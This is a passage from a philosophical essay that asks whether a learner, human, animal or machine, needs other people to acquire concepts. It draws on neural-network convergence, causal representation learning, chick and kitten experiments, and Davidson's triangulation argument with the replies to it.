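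On this view, the evidence supports only the claim that large networks develop similar useful structures. Anyone making a stronger claim would have to explain which internal states have content, how the rest of the network uses them, and how they contribute to success or failure at particular tasks. The paper also cites the correction by Gröger and colleagues in support of its objection, but that correction seems to address a different problem. It removes chance similarity between networks, and the disjunction problem would remain even if none of the similarity were due to chance.

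Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, had already suggested that the shared structure might solve the grounding problem. Hikers encounter mountains, trails and campsites together and then use the words for them together, so a language model gives the words similar vectors. Photographs preserve much the same pattern. According to Ramidi and Scharp, words in a language model have meaning because patterns among things cause the patterns among words through people's experience, so the model does not need a separate sensory link for each word.

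They accept that the structure is shared but reject the idea that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. The word "dragon" has almost the same position in English and Portuguese models, close to the words for serpents and monsters, although dragons do not exist.

Like other causal replies to Newman's objection, this account rules out arbitrary relations, but it does not yet solve the disjunction problem, because the causal history includes images of cups as well as cups. Ramidi and Scharp say that the patterns must be caused "in the right way", but they only sketch what that involves, using an example in which two people look at the same dog and one photographs it while the other describes it. They add that people may have to triangulate with one another to create some representations. So their explanation of why separate networks agree starts with people attending to the same thing,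 which a defender of the social account could accept.

### Learners with the same textbook

The networks in these experiments did not exchange messages, unlike agents that align by communicating, but they may have reached similar concepts because people had already shaped their training data. Much of the evidence for convergence has this problem. People chose the images on Wikipedia and wrote their captions, and photographers decided what to point their cameras at.

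Ramidi and Scharp trace the human influence back to how images are recorded and stored. Ordinary cameras record only the light that people can see, usually from about eye level, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. Similar training methods may also push different networks towards similar structures. Another possible influence, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people.

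Some of this influence shows up in the scores. In the original experiments, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, agreed with language models more closely than the other vision networks did. Vision networks trained without captions still showed some agreement, so agreement does not require captions, though people had also selected the images those networks learned from.

The results are therefore evidence that networks can agree on broad categories without communicating with each other, but not that they could do so without people shaping their data. Much of the agreement may still come from the world itself. People photograph cups with saucers partly because cups sit on saucers, and the scores don't separate this influence from people's choices about what to record.

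Ramidi and Scharp propose training separate networks on images, sounds and descriptions from a simulated world, then checking whether they recover its hidden factors. This would show whether agreement reflects the structure of that world, but a programmer would still have chosen the factors. Another test could use an unaimed camera and touch sensors to record a place that nobody had arranged. If networks trained separately on the two recordings picked out the same objects, their agreement would be much less likely to come from human categories in the data.

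## Learning by acting without a partner

A robot alone in a kitchen can lift a cup, look underneath it and put it back, but nobody names the cup or corrects the robot's mistakes. The interactive account holds that this contact with objects is enough to ground concepts, while the social account also requires contact with people. The two kinds of contact usually occur together, because creatures that handle objects mostly live among others that do the same. Researchers can separate them by studying learners that act without a partner, such as simulated robots and newly hatched chicks raised alone.

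### A café at closing time

Suppose a learner watches recordings of a café where the waiters clear the cups just after someone dims the lights for the evening. A model trained to predict later frames could use the lights to predict when the cups will disappear, without using the waiters' movements, and do almost as well in this café. A learner that could dim the lights at noon would find that the cups stayed on the tables.

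Resani and Shi (2026) argue in *Do-JEPA* that the general problem is a hidden cause that can affect both the actions in a recording and the rest of the scene. A model can then fit the recording while attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error won't reveal the mistake. To avoid this, they save the complete state of a simulation and run it forward twice, once with an action and once without. Everything else is the same, so any difference between the runs is an effect of the action. They train the model to predict this difference.

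A control model trained on exactly the same runs but never had to compare them. On three sets of simulated robot tasks, the paired training gave about 20 per cent less error in predicted effects than the control when the physics differed from that in training. Both models saw the same interventions, so the benefit came from the comparison. Training a model this way from scratch made it worse at predicting what actually happened next, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. A real robot could only approximate the method, since it can't lift a cup and leave it alone at the same time. It would have to lift the cup many times and compare the results with similar occasions when it did nothing.

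### Holding the saucer still

Still images alone could not tell the learner in the rotation example whether to use size and brightness or two mixtures of them. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved that experiments can settle questions like this. Their theorem concerns hidden factors z₁, …, z_d and an image-maker g that turns them into images. It assumes that:

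- g is a polynomial of finite degree, and different values of the factors always produce different images;
- across all the images, the factors vary enough to fill a region, so no factor is simply a function of the others;
- in one group of images, a single factor z_i keeps the same value, while the others still vary enough to fill a region of their own.

The learner must reproduce every image from d variables of its own, using a polynomial of the same degree. It must also keep one of these variables, ẑ, constant throughout the special group. It then follows that

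ẑ = e z_i + b

for some numbers e and b. In other words, the learner has found the factor, apart from its unit and zero point. It doesn't need to know in advance which factor stayed constant, or at what value. The theorem also allows the factors to depend on one another, which matters for cups and saucers because they usually move together.

Let c be the position of a cup along a table and s the position of its saucer. In the recordings, the cup always sits on the saucer, though often a little off centre. A learner might describe each scene by the midpoint m = (c + s)/2 and the offset d = c − s, and reproduce every frame perfectly. The learner then lifts the cup off and sets it down in various places, leaving the saucer at s = 0.3. With the cup at 0.5, m is 0.4 and d is 0.2. With the cup at 0.9, both are 0.6. Both variables change when the cup moves, but m − d/2, which equals the saucer's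 position s, stays at 0.3.

Reproducing the images with polynomials already forces each of the learner's variables to be a weighted sum of c and s plus a constant. A variable that stays constant while the cup is lifted must give c no weight, because otherwise it would change as the cup moved. Lifting the cup therefore identifies the saucer. To identify the cup, the learner could hold it in the air and slide the saucer around beneath it. Pulling the saucer with the cup still on it would not help, because both would move.

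The theorem takes the number of factors as given, so it does not directly help the learner that uses a single variable for cup and saucer. Acting helps that learner in a simpler way, because when it lifts the cup, it sees the saucer alone for the first time.

Real images also break the first assumption. A cup can hide its saucer completely, and then different positions of the saucer produce the same image. Ahuja and colleagues tested their method on simple computer-generated pictures of two balls, using a score that is 100 when the recovered variables match the true ones perfectly. The scores were between 33 and 43 when they held each coordinate at one value, and rose to between 81 and 88 when they held it at nine values in turn. On artificial data that did come from polynomials, one value per factor was enough for scores of 95 or more.

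A theorem in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) places no restriction on how the factors produce the data, but requires two interventions on each factor. A learner can recover the hidden variables and still lack a valid model of what interventions do, as an example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows.

### Drescher's hidden objects

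A learner also needs to represent a cup that it can't currently see or touch. *Made-Up Minds* (1991), by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, describes a program that could do this. Drescher's program, the schema mechanism, follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that infants build their knowledge of objects through their own actions, starting from little more than reflexes.

A schema consists of a context, an action and a result (Johnston, 2023, *The Construction of Reality in an AI*). In one of Johnston's examples, the context is seeing the hand at one position, the action is moving it backward, and the result is seeing it at another position. The program discovers schemas by comparing how often a result follows an action with how often it occurs otherwise, which Drescher called marginal attribution. Suppose the program touches something after 20 of every 100 reaches to the left,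 but at only 1 in 100 other moments. Most reaches to the left touch nothing, but they make a touch 20 times as likely, so the program creates a schema for reaching left. It then looks for contexts in which the schema is more reliable, such as seeing a shape on the left.

Sometimes no sensation supplies the missing context. If the program is looking the other way, two reaches can begin with the same sensations, but only one touches an object. Successful reaches tend to come in runs, though, because an object that was there a moment ago is probably still there. The program then creates a *synthetic item*, a new element that stands for whatever condition makes the reach succeed, in this case the presence of an object on the left. A successful reach turns the item on and a failed one turns it off. The program can learn other signs of the condition, such as having seen the object before looking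 away, and it can use the item in new schemas.

Drescher's program introduces a new term because the old ones can't explain when its action succeeds, and then gathers evidence about when the new term applies. This doesn't require the kind of definition that Quine found missing from Carnap's system.

This lets a solitary learner detect one kind of mistake, which gives it some protection against the disjunction problem. A photograph of a cup might turn the item on, but the hand would touch nothing cup-shaped, and the failed reach would turn the item off. But the item stands for something like *a touchable thing on the left*, so swapping one cup for another would not affect it. According to Johnston, Drescher focused on the first five sub-stages of Piaget's sensorimotor stage, which covers the first two years of life, and assumed that the mechanism would also apply to later stages.

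### Kittens and chicks

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on whether animals need to move themselves to learn from what they see. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions inside a striped cylinder. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements turned a carousel that carried the other kitten in a small gondola, so both saw much the same thing. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither at first, but they caught up after a couple of days of moving freely in the light.

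Held and Hein's experiment with kittens suggests that an animal needs to connect what it sees with its own movements before it can use sight to guide them. However, they tested how the kittens placed their paws and where they stepped, not whether they recognised objects.

In a 2013 study, Justin Wood tested recognition in newborn chicks. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) describes the data from 35 chicks. After hatching in darkness, each chick lived alone in a chamber with two screens and no real objects. For the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks normally become attached to a conspicuous object that they see soon after hatching, a process called imprinting.

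In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. Wood recorded which screen the chick spent more time near. The chick's object appeared from twelve ranges of view, eleven of them new, while the unfamiliar object always appeared from familiar angles. On most trials the unfamiliar object was therefore a closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before, so a chick that only compared images would have gone to the wrong screen. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) gives the scores as 79 per cent for familiar views and 69 per cent for new ones, where chance is 50 per cent.

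So a chick can learn to recognise an object from new angles without anyone naming it, pointing to it or correcting the chick. Davidson's triangulation requires two creatures that respond to each other, and nothing in the chamber responded to the chick. The virtual object may have been company of a sort, since chicks in nature usually imprint on their mother, but it rocked in the same way whatever the chick did.

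The experiment tests only part of what a concept of the object would require. The chick never encountered a second, identical object that it could confuse with its own, and nothing regularly accompanied the object the way a saucer accompanies a cup. All the chicks could move around, so the results also don't show whether moving was necessary.

### Machines in the chick's chamber

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put simulated robots in a virtual copy of the chamber. Each robot had a camera and could move forwards or backwards and turn. Its neural network started with random connections and learned from rewards the robot generated itself, which were larger when it encountered something new. After a million steps, the researchers stopped the learning and gave the robots the chicks' test.

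All the chicks in this comparison had imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the 312 robots had. The gap was larger for recognition across the new views, where 87 per cent of the chicks reliably preferred their own object but only 5 per cent of the robots did. Another 21 per cent of the robots favoured the unfamiliar object, which was the closer match in pixels.

These numbers may understate how well the robots recognised objects. Chicks want to stay near what they know, but the robots had trained to seek novelty. A robot that recognised its object perfectly might have learned to leave it for something new, and the test would count this as a failure of recognition.

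Later work from the same laboratory used a different test and found no such gap. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained vision transformers, networks with few built-in assumptions about space, on 80,000 images for each rearing condition, recorded as a simulated agent moved through the chamber. One version learned by giving similar representations to images less than a third of a second apart. The networks matched or beat the chicks at recognising the object from new angles, except for a drop in the smallest network's performance. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, so the networks did not need more images than a chick receives.

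But the networks' main scores came from a simple classifier that the researchers added afterwards and trained on labelled images of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve ranges of view. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one object before the test. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the classifier with a decoder that used no labels, the network still did better than chance, which is a weaker result but a fairer comparison.

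The two machine studies are compatible because they measure different things. The robots had to recognise the object and go to it, whereas the transformers only had to represent it in a way that a separate classifier could use. The transformers also learned passively, which Pandey and colleagues list as a limitation. Together with the kitten experiment, these results suggest to me that a changing viewpoint may be enough for learning to recognise an object, even if the learner doesn't control it, but that learning to guide action by vision takes practice at acting. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the carried kittens caught up quickly and the robots' training goals were very unlike a chick's.

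### What the chick already had

Pandey and colleagues argue that a generic learning system with no built-in knowledge of objects can learn to recognise them. But a chick hatches with a tendency to approach and stay near certain things, and it has only a limited period in which to become attached to them. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood note that newborn visual systems already process images in a series of stages and preserve the layout of the retina, as convolutional networks do.

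The transformer also had a useful assumption built in, that images close together in time should have similar representations. This suits a world in which objects persist, and it is very unlikely to cause errors in a chamber with a single object. On a kitchen table, it would also favour grouping a cup with its saucer, because the learner nearly always sees them together.

The assumptions in an animal's brain can be much more specific. Pezzulo and colleagues describe recordings from the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. Even when researchers held the worm still, its neural activity cycled through patterns corresponding to crawling forward, reversing and turning. In mammals, some cells that track location show organised activity before the animal has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns this activity with the surroundings.

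A chick that learns alone is therefore using abilities that evolution selected through its ancestors' interactions with the world, including with their own mothers and chicks. This makes the chick a poor example of a learner that constructs objects from raw data, though still a good example of one that learns about a particular object without a partner, because no ancestor saw the virtual object on the screen.

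### An empty grid

In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, Fang (2026) trained a small world model in a far simpler setting. An agent moved at random around an empty grid and saw only the squares near it. The model received no words or rewards. It compressed each view into 32 numbers and learned to predict how an action would change those numbers.

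After 100,000 steps, a simple classifier could use these numbers to tell, with 65 per cent accuracy, which of four directions the agent was facing. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but the classifier reached 55 per cent with an untrained network, so learning added only about ten points. Fang also checked whether nearby positions had similar representations. The correlation rose clearly, from 0.03 without training to 0.14 with it, but was still weak.

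The model failed in a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, where its accuracy on direction never exceeded 30 per cent. The agent spent less than 3 per cent of its time outside the room where it started, which shows that a learner acting at random may never produce the experience it needs.

Fang's results show that a model can learn some spatial structure without language. They don't show that it had to act, because the agent moved at random, regardless of what the model had learned. A recording of another random agent, with its actions noted, would have provided equivalent data. Researchers could test the value of acting with a machine version of the kitten carousel, in which one model chooses where to go and a second receives the same views and a record of the same actions. Choosing would matter in itself if only the first model learned well, whereas the benefit would lie in the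 data if both did.

### Action first, language later

Pezzulo and colleagues argue from neuroscience that current AI systems learn in the wrong order. Developers often train a language model first and add images and actions later. In humans, they say, world models came first and language was attached to them later. A child who has dropped and broken things can connect the word "fragile" to that experience.

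Several of their examples suggest that an acting animal has a signal that a video model lacks. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory systems, which use it to cancel the sensations the movement is about to cause. This helps the animal distinguish changes it made from changes that happened anyway. The theorem by Ahuja and colleagues relies on a similar distinction, because the learner has to know which images belong to the experiment.

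Animals also have their own measures of whether an action has helped, such as hunger, pain and cold, so no engineer has to define a reward for them. The functional theories of meaning hold that a state's content depends on what it was kept for during learning. If so, these signals could help fix that content without a partner.

The order of development is weaker evidence than these mechanisms, because humans learning to act before they speak doesn't show that a machine must do the same. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that active and passive learning might arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. They also say that the models beneath language come from interaction with both the physical and the social environment, and that people later build *shared* world models through joint learning. So they don't describe a learner who finishes a world model alone before meeting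 other people. Their case is mainly for action before language, and it is hard to tell from human infants what action alone would achieve, because infants have company from birth.

### Films of other people's hands

A defender of passive learning can reply that videos already show plenty of interventions, such as people lifting cups, sliding saucers and switching on lamps. The learner may therefore not need to do these things itself. The success of the zero-shot world model, which learned only from children's recordings, supports this reply.

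Ahuja and colleagues' theorem applies even to ordinary images that someone has sorted, for example by choosing those with the same background colour. It doesn't matter who held the factor constant, or whether anyone did. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that unordered still images can't show how actions change a world. For instance, if an action changes an agent's colour, the stills would be the same whether the order was red, green, blue or red, blue, green. But by "interaction" they mean data that record an observation, an action and the next observation, so a film with the actions noted would be enough, even if the learner never acted.

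Ordinary films are harder to learn from. They rarely come with a record of the actions, so the learner has to infer these from the images. They also tend to hold several factors constant at once, whereas the theorem requires a group of frames in which only one is constant. When a hand lifts a cup, for example, the saucer and the table stay still, and the lighting usually stays the same. People also act for reasons, so their actions can coincide with other changes. Waiters clear the cups at closing time, when the lighting may change too. Recordings from many cafés with different routines would make it easier to distinguish changes in lighting from the waiters' actions.

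Video may well be enough for common actions on common objects. Learning from it does involve other people, but only to carry out the experiments that the learner watches. They don't need to know that the learner exists or tell it when it is wrong. However, the learner can't ask for an experiment that its videos leave out. A robot could carry out that experiment itself, but only if it had some reason to try.

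## Arguments that concepts require other people

The main philosophical case for the social account is Donald Davidson's argument that a creature that has always been alone has no concepts. He thought that nothing about such a creature settles what its responses are about, and that it could not have the idea of being wrong. The robot alone in the kitchen might try every experiment it can, lifting cups, sliding saucers out from under them, and learning that its gripper closes on nothing when it reaches for a photograph. Even if it then did well on most tests for a reliable concept, Davidson would have denied that it has any concepts.

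### Two lines that cross at a cup

When a creature sees a cup and reaches for it, the reach has many causes. Light bounced off the cup, formed an image on the retina and set off signals in the optic nerve. Earlier, a potter made the cup and someone switched on a lamp. If a thought is about whatever typically causes it, we need a reason to say that the creature's thought is about the cup and not the retinal image or the lamp.

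In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson compared the role of a second creature in thought to measuring distance. He imagined being bolted to the earth, so that he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can walk around can sight the object from both ends of a baseline. If the baseline is 10 metres long and the object lies at 45 degrees to the baseline from each end, it must be 5 metres away from the baseline, because the two lines of sight cross only there. Similarly, when two people respond to a cup, the causes of their responses pass through different eyes but meet at the cup.

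Philosophers disagree about how the parts of his argument fit together. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out two separate arguments, one about what thoughts are about and one about the idea of error. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, combines them into a single argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. What a creature's most basic thoughts are about depends partly on what in its surroundings typically causes them.
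2. The responses of a creature that has always been alone have many typical causes, at many distances, and each cause has many aspects. Nothing about the creature singles out one of them.
3. When two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses, the object stands out as the cause they have in common.
4. A concept of the object takes more than this. The creature itself has to count some causes as alike, and it must be possible for it to get this wrong.
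5. To do so, the creature needs the concept of objectivity, which is the idea that things can differ from how they seem.
6. Only creatures that talk to each other can have this idea, because only they can disagree and then settle the matter in a way that does not depend on one party's say-so.
7. So a creature that has never talked with another has no concepts.

Verheggen uses the term *distance problem* for the question of where the relevant cause lies along the chain. The *aspect problem* is that the cup is also a white thing, a container and a piece of crockery, so a response to the cup is a response to all of these.

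The conclusion requires people to have talked with others about only some of the kinds of things they have concepts of. Verheggen says that someone could mean *table* by "table" without ever having discussed a table with anyone, as long as some of her other words got their meaning through such discussions. A robot that had learned a few words among people could therefore form further concepts alone.

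### Lionesses without words

Davidson distinguished wordless triangulation from linguistic triangulation. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, describes his example of the wordless kind, in which two lionesses hunt a gazelle. Each watches the gazelle and the other lioness, and adjusts to what the other does. Davidson thought this was enough to say that they are responding to the gazelle and not to the stimulation of their own eyes. He did not think it gave them a concept of a gazelle, because nothing settles whether they are responding to it as a gazelle, as food or as something that runs. He thought settling this required linguistic triangulation, as when a child and a teacher say conflicting things about an animal and work out who is right.

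Unlike Davidson, Verheggen thinks a solitary animal can respond to distant things, so she does not regard the distance problem as a real problem. Her version of the argument therefore depends entirely on the aspect problem and on language. The chicks that learned to recognise an object while living alone are not a counterexample, because she can agree that they respond to the object but deny that they have a concept of it. By the same reasoning, two robots that carried a table together without words would be no closer to having concepts than one robot.

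Davidson said little about how a creature gets from wordless to linguistic triangulation. Christensen (2025), in *Situated psychology as triangulated*, repeats the philosopher John McDowell's complaint that Davidson starts with two fully formed thinkers. Christensen tries to fill this gap with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on infants, who start to share attention to objects with adults at around nine months. If this is an early form of triangulation, it falls somewhere between what the lionesses do and a conversation, which makes it harder to defend a sharp line between creatures with and without concepts.

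### Surprise at an empty pocket

Davidson used an example to argue for the link between thought and objectivity. He believes that he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds nothing. He claimed that to be surprised, he must not only change his mind but also notice a contrast between what he believed and how things are, which is a belief about a belief. He held that any creature that has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise. Having beliefs would then require the concept of belief, and with it the concept of objective truth, because a belief is something that can be true or false.

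The obvious objection is that animals seem to have beliefs without thinking about beliefs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves up a nearby maple, but the dog barks up the oak. People would naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson pointed out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. There seems to be no way to tell. He also doubted that the dog could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water. He accepted that attributing beliefs to dogs helps people predict what the dogs do, but someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might find it just as useful to suppose that a missile wants to hit a plane.

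Ludwig replies that the difficulty may lie in our vocabulary. Human words draw finer distinctions than a dog does, so several descriptions may fit the dog's belief equally well, just as different scales can describe the same temperatures. "The oak" is therefore too precise, but the dog may still have a belief about where the cat is. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words*, argues that Davidson did not really hold that all thought depends on language. That is hard to reconcile with "Rational Animals", where Davidson says that a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language.

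Davidson himself identified the largest gap in the argument. He thought conversation was clearly enough to give someone the idea of objective truth, since two people who disagree about a cup must both assume there is a cup that either of them could be wrong about. To complete the argument, he had to show that nothing else could provide this idea. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, and he offered the comparison with being bolted to the earth instead of a proof.

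### A diary that nobody else can check

Davidson and Verheggen both draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein to fill this gap. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. The sensation has no outward signs, so the writer can rely only on an impression that it is the same as before. Whatever seems right to the writer will count as right, and Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk of being right here. Calling up another memory would not help if nothing can test that memory either. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

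The diary is a special case, however, because it records a sensation that only one person can have. A cup can be inspected in many ways. If a solitary robot reaches for a cup and its gripper closes on a photograph, the robot has evidence of its mistake beyond its own impression. To apply the point to cups, Verheggen has to show that a solitary creature cannot make proper use of such evidence.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drew a more general problem from the same book. He invented an operation, *quus*, which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers:

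x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit quus as well as plus. Quus gives the same results as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. When she now works out 68 + 57, she answers 125, but it is hard to say what makes 125 right and 5 wrong, given how she used the plus sign before. Her past answers do not decide it, and any instructions she gave herself could be understood in two ways. Her inclination to say 125 does not decide it either, because people are also inclined to make mistakes.

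Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about a speaker that settles whether she means addition. Instead, other people say that she means addition when her answers agree with theirs, and deny it when they don't. On this reading, a person considered in isolation cannot follow a rule correctly or incorrectly.

Everything the community's members have ever said also fits deviant rules, which is a problem for this reading. Verheggen objects that Kripke treats the members' agreement as a brute fact and doesn't explain how they reach it. Davidson was less troubled by deviant rules. In "The Second Person" (1992), he said that the longer an interpretation of someone's words succeeds, the more reason there is to expect it to keep succeeding, as with any other prediction. He also did not require speakers to share a language. In his view, two people can use different words for cups as long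 as each understands the other, so a speaker needs only one other person.

### A tie under electric light

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the starting point of the constructional account. Many empiricists had assumed that some experiences are "given", meaning that having them is enough to know something, without relying on any other knowledge. In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars argued that nothing could be given in this sense. A bare sensation of green is not a claim that anything is green, so it cannot be a reason to believe that something is. A judgement that something is green can be a reason, but making it requires already having the concept of green, so the concept cannot come from the judgement.

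Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John says that a tie is green, but when a friend takes him outside, he sees that it is blue. He eventually learns to say, indoors, that such a tie *looks* green. To say this, he needs to know what it is for a tie to be green and which conditions are good for judging colours. Talk about how things look therefore comes after talk about how they are, the reverse of the order in Carnap's construction. Carnap's subject starts by finding two experiences alike, and for Sellars that would already be a judgement.

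Sellars thought that people acquire concepts by learning a language and its standards for giving reasons. His argument against the given does not establish this by itself. It implies that nobody can get a concept from sensation alone, but it doesn't show that other people are necessary. In his example, a friend takes John outside a shop to see the color of a tie in daylight, but John could have carried the tie outside without him.

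### A second camera and a second look

If a partner is needed only to provide another viewpoint, a second camera might do instead. A robot with two cameras a few centimetres apart could work out the distance to a cup by trigonometry, and the theorems about paired views show that two pictures of one scene can help a learner find the right hidden variables. A state that responds only when both cameras register a cup will not respond to a smudge on one lens, but it might still represent a pattern across the two sensors rather than the cup. The cameras also cannot disagree in the way Davidson had in mind. When their signals conflict, the robot has to decide which one to trust, whereas a partner has its own view and may refuse to give it up.

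A later look by the same learner seems more promising. Ludwig imagines someone who sees a man on a hillside, walks towards him for two minutes and finds only a small withered tree. Trees do not take root in two minutes and men do not turn into trees, so the walker has to give up a belief. If he has the idea of a false belief, he can obviously use it here without anyone else present.

Verheggen answers cases like this with the example of a solitary woman who has regularly picked blackberries from the same bush, in a passage that Ludwig (2020) quotes in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*. One day the woman finds no berries. She might conclude that her belief about the bush was false, or that she took a wrong turn and this is another bush. Verheggen says that either conclusion will be correct according to her, since nobody else has a say. If two pickers disagreed about the bush, they would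 have to settle the dispute between them, and neither could decide the outcome alone.

Ludwig objects that wrong decisions have consequences. If the woman decides that she took a wrong turn, she can look for the stream and the oddly shaped rock that she remembers beside her usual bush. If she finds them beside this bush, she has evidence against her decision. She could explain away the rock as well, but two pickers could do the same, and they could agree on the wrong bush. Facts about the bush can make a judgement wrong whether one person makes it or two, and the woman can investigate those facts alone. Ludwig's argument seems stronger. A companion would help her find mistakes sooner by noticing things she missed, but this supports only the weakest claim about social interaction, that it makes concepts more reliable.

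Another question is whether the learner needs a partner or only the ability to interact with one. In *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating. Ludwig adds that we judge which concepts someone has by what she can do, not by how she acquired the ability. If they are right, a new copy of a network that learned among people has the original's concepts as soon as it starts running.

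### Why two should fare better than one

Two observers' responses usually have more than one cause in common. In Ludwig's example, two people watching the news exclaim at the same moment. The shared causes include the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable and the distant event in the report. If their exclamations were about the nearest shared cause, they would be about the light, but the two people may well be talking about the event. Adding a second observer of a cup rules out causes that occur only in the first observer's eye. But the lamp lighting the cup and the potter's work in making it are causes of both observers' responses, so something else has to rule them out.

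Ludwig's more general objection begins with Robin, an exact physical copy of a living person, who forms by a freak accident from sand, sea water and coconuts and wakes up on a desert island. She builds a shelter, complains aloud when a bush has no berries and arranges rocks to spell "HELP". She has never met anyone, so on Davidson's view she has no thoughts. Friday, a copy of the original person's best friend, has appeared on the other side of the island. The two meet and soon argue about whether they have picked from a certain bush before.

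Suppose that Robin's behaviour while she is alone fits two accounts of what she means, one ordinary and one bizarre. If nothing about her decides between them, the same should be true of Friday. When they meet, the ordinary accounts of what each means will fit together, and Robin and Friday will appear to be discussing a bush. But the bizarre accounts should fit together as well. If Robin's word "bush" might stand for a pattern of light that bushes give off, so might Friday's, and their conversation would be the same. (Two learners that both describe cups by the mixed variables u and v are in much the same position.) So if Robin had no definite thoughts before she met Friday, meeting him has not given her any.

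Verheggen replies that Ludwig is looking at the pair as a detached observer. In her view, the speakers themselves have to settle which aspects of the world their words are about, and nobody can describe how they do it without already treating them as people who mean things. An observer who cannot talk with Robin and Friday cannot interpret them at all. The difficulty with this reply is that, if it is correct, researchers could have a complete record of what two machines did and sent to each other and still be unable to tell whether the exchange had given either one a concept.

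Ludwig also questions the argument's assumption that something independent of thoughts must determine what they are about. Aboutness could instead be a basic fact with no further explanation. Davidson supports the assumption partly by claiming that thought requires language, which is what he wanted to prove. Verheggen answers that philosophers should not give up on an explanation too soon. This is reasonable advice, but it gives no reason to think that the explanation has to be social.

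### The size of a cup and the size of its image

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that a creature can represent objective features of the world without any idea of objectivity. His main evidence is perceptual constancy. A cup 10 centimetres tall takes up about 5.7 degrees of the visual field from a metre away and about 2.9 degrees from two metres, but people see it as much the same size. The visual system has to use information about distance to separate the size of the cup from the size of the image. It can also make mistakes. If misleading cues make a tiny model cup seem further away than it is, the cup will look too big.

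Vision scientists can explain an animal's perceptual successes and mistakes without assuming that it has an idea of error, and Burge points to perceptual constancies in creatures as simple as bees. These constancies answer the distance problem well without requiring a partner, because the internal state follows the cup's size while the image changes.

Constancy does not answer the aspect problem, though, and Burge himself distinguishes perception from thought that uses concepts. Suppose the robot reaches for each of ten cups that are all white, graspable and in the same kitchen. Offering it a blue cup would rule out one possibility, but only if we can say whether it responds in the same way, and any two responses are alike in some respects and different in others. Verheggen concludes that the creature itself has to take certain cases as alike and understand that it could be mistaken about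 them. She therefore thinks that fixing meanings and grasping objectivity happen together, because each requires the other.

Critics call this circular, because it seems that only someone who already has a language could fix the meanings a language needs. Verheggen accepts the circularity. She claims to give necessary conditions for meaning, not to explain how to produce it from something simpler.

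Burge's case does more damage to the other part of Verheggen's claim, that a creature whose responses can be wrong must know that they can be wrong. On the functional accounts of meaning, if a robot has kept a state because it helps with lifting cups, that state is in error when a photograph of a cup triggers it, even if the robot cannot think about errors. The correction test requires only that someone or something can find a mistake and that the learner can then fix it. Verheggen may be describing a richer kind of concept, which a thinker can explain, defend and revise in conversation, but her argument does not show that a solitary learner would fail the four tests.

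### Promises and prices

If everyone disappeared, a cup would still be on the table, but it would no longer have a price. The philosopher John Searle explains facts that depend on people's agreement, such as prices, with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a small metal disc counts as a pound coin in Britain because people there treat it as one. Being a cup depends partly on people, since they make cups for drinking, but whether a cup holds coffee does not depend on anyone's agreement.

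Prices cannot exist without people, but this does not settle whether a learner must interact with people to have the concept of a price. From video of a market stall, a learner could see cups and money changing hands and predict that a chipped cup will sell for less. The learner would have more trouble with the tag on a cup that nobody has bought. The number on that tag is a price because the seller is offering to sell the cup for that amount, and the offer can stand even if no sale follows.

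Promises are an even harder case. Verheggen discusses someone who promises to visit a friend in Chicago as soon as it is sunny, and then loses interest when the sun comes out. The promise still binds, whereas a promise that people make only to themselves arguably lapses once they stop caring about it, so the other person affects what the promise is. A learner that treated "I promise to come" as a sign that the speaker will probably come would miss the friend's role. The friend could release the speaker from the promise beforehand and has a right to complain if the speaker breaks it, whereas a failed forecast is only wrong.

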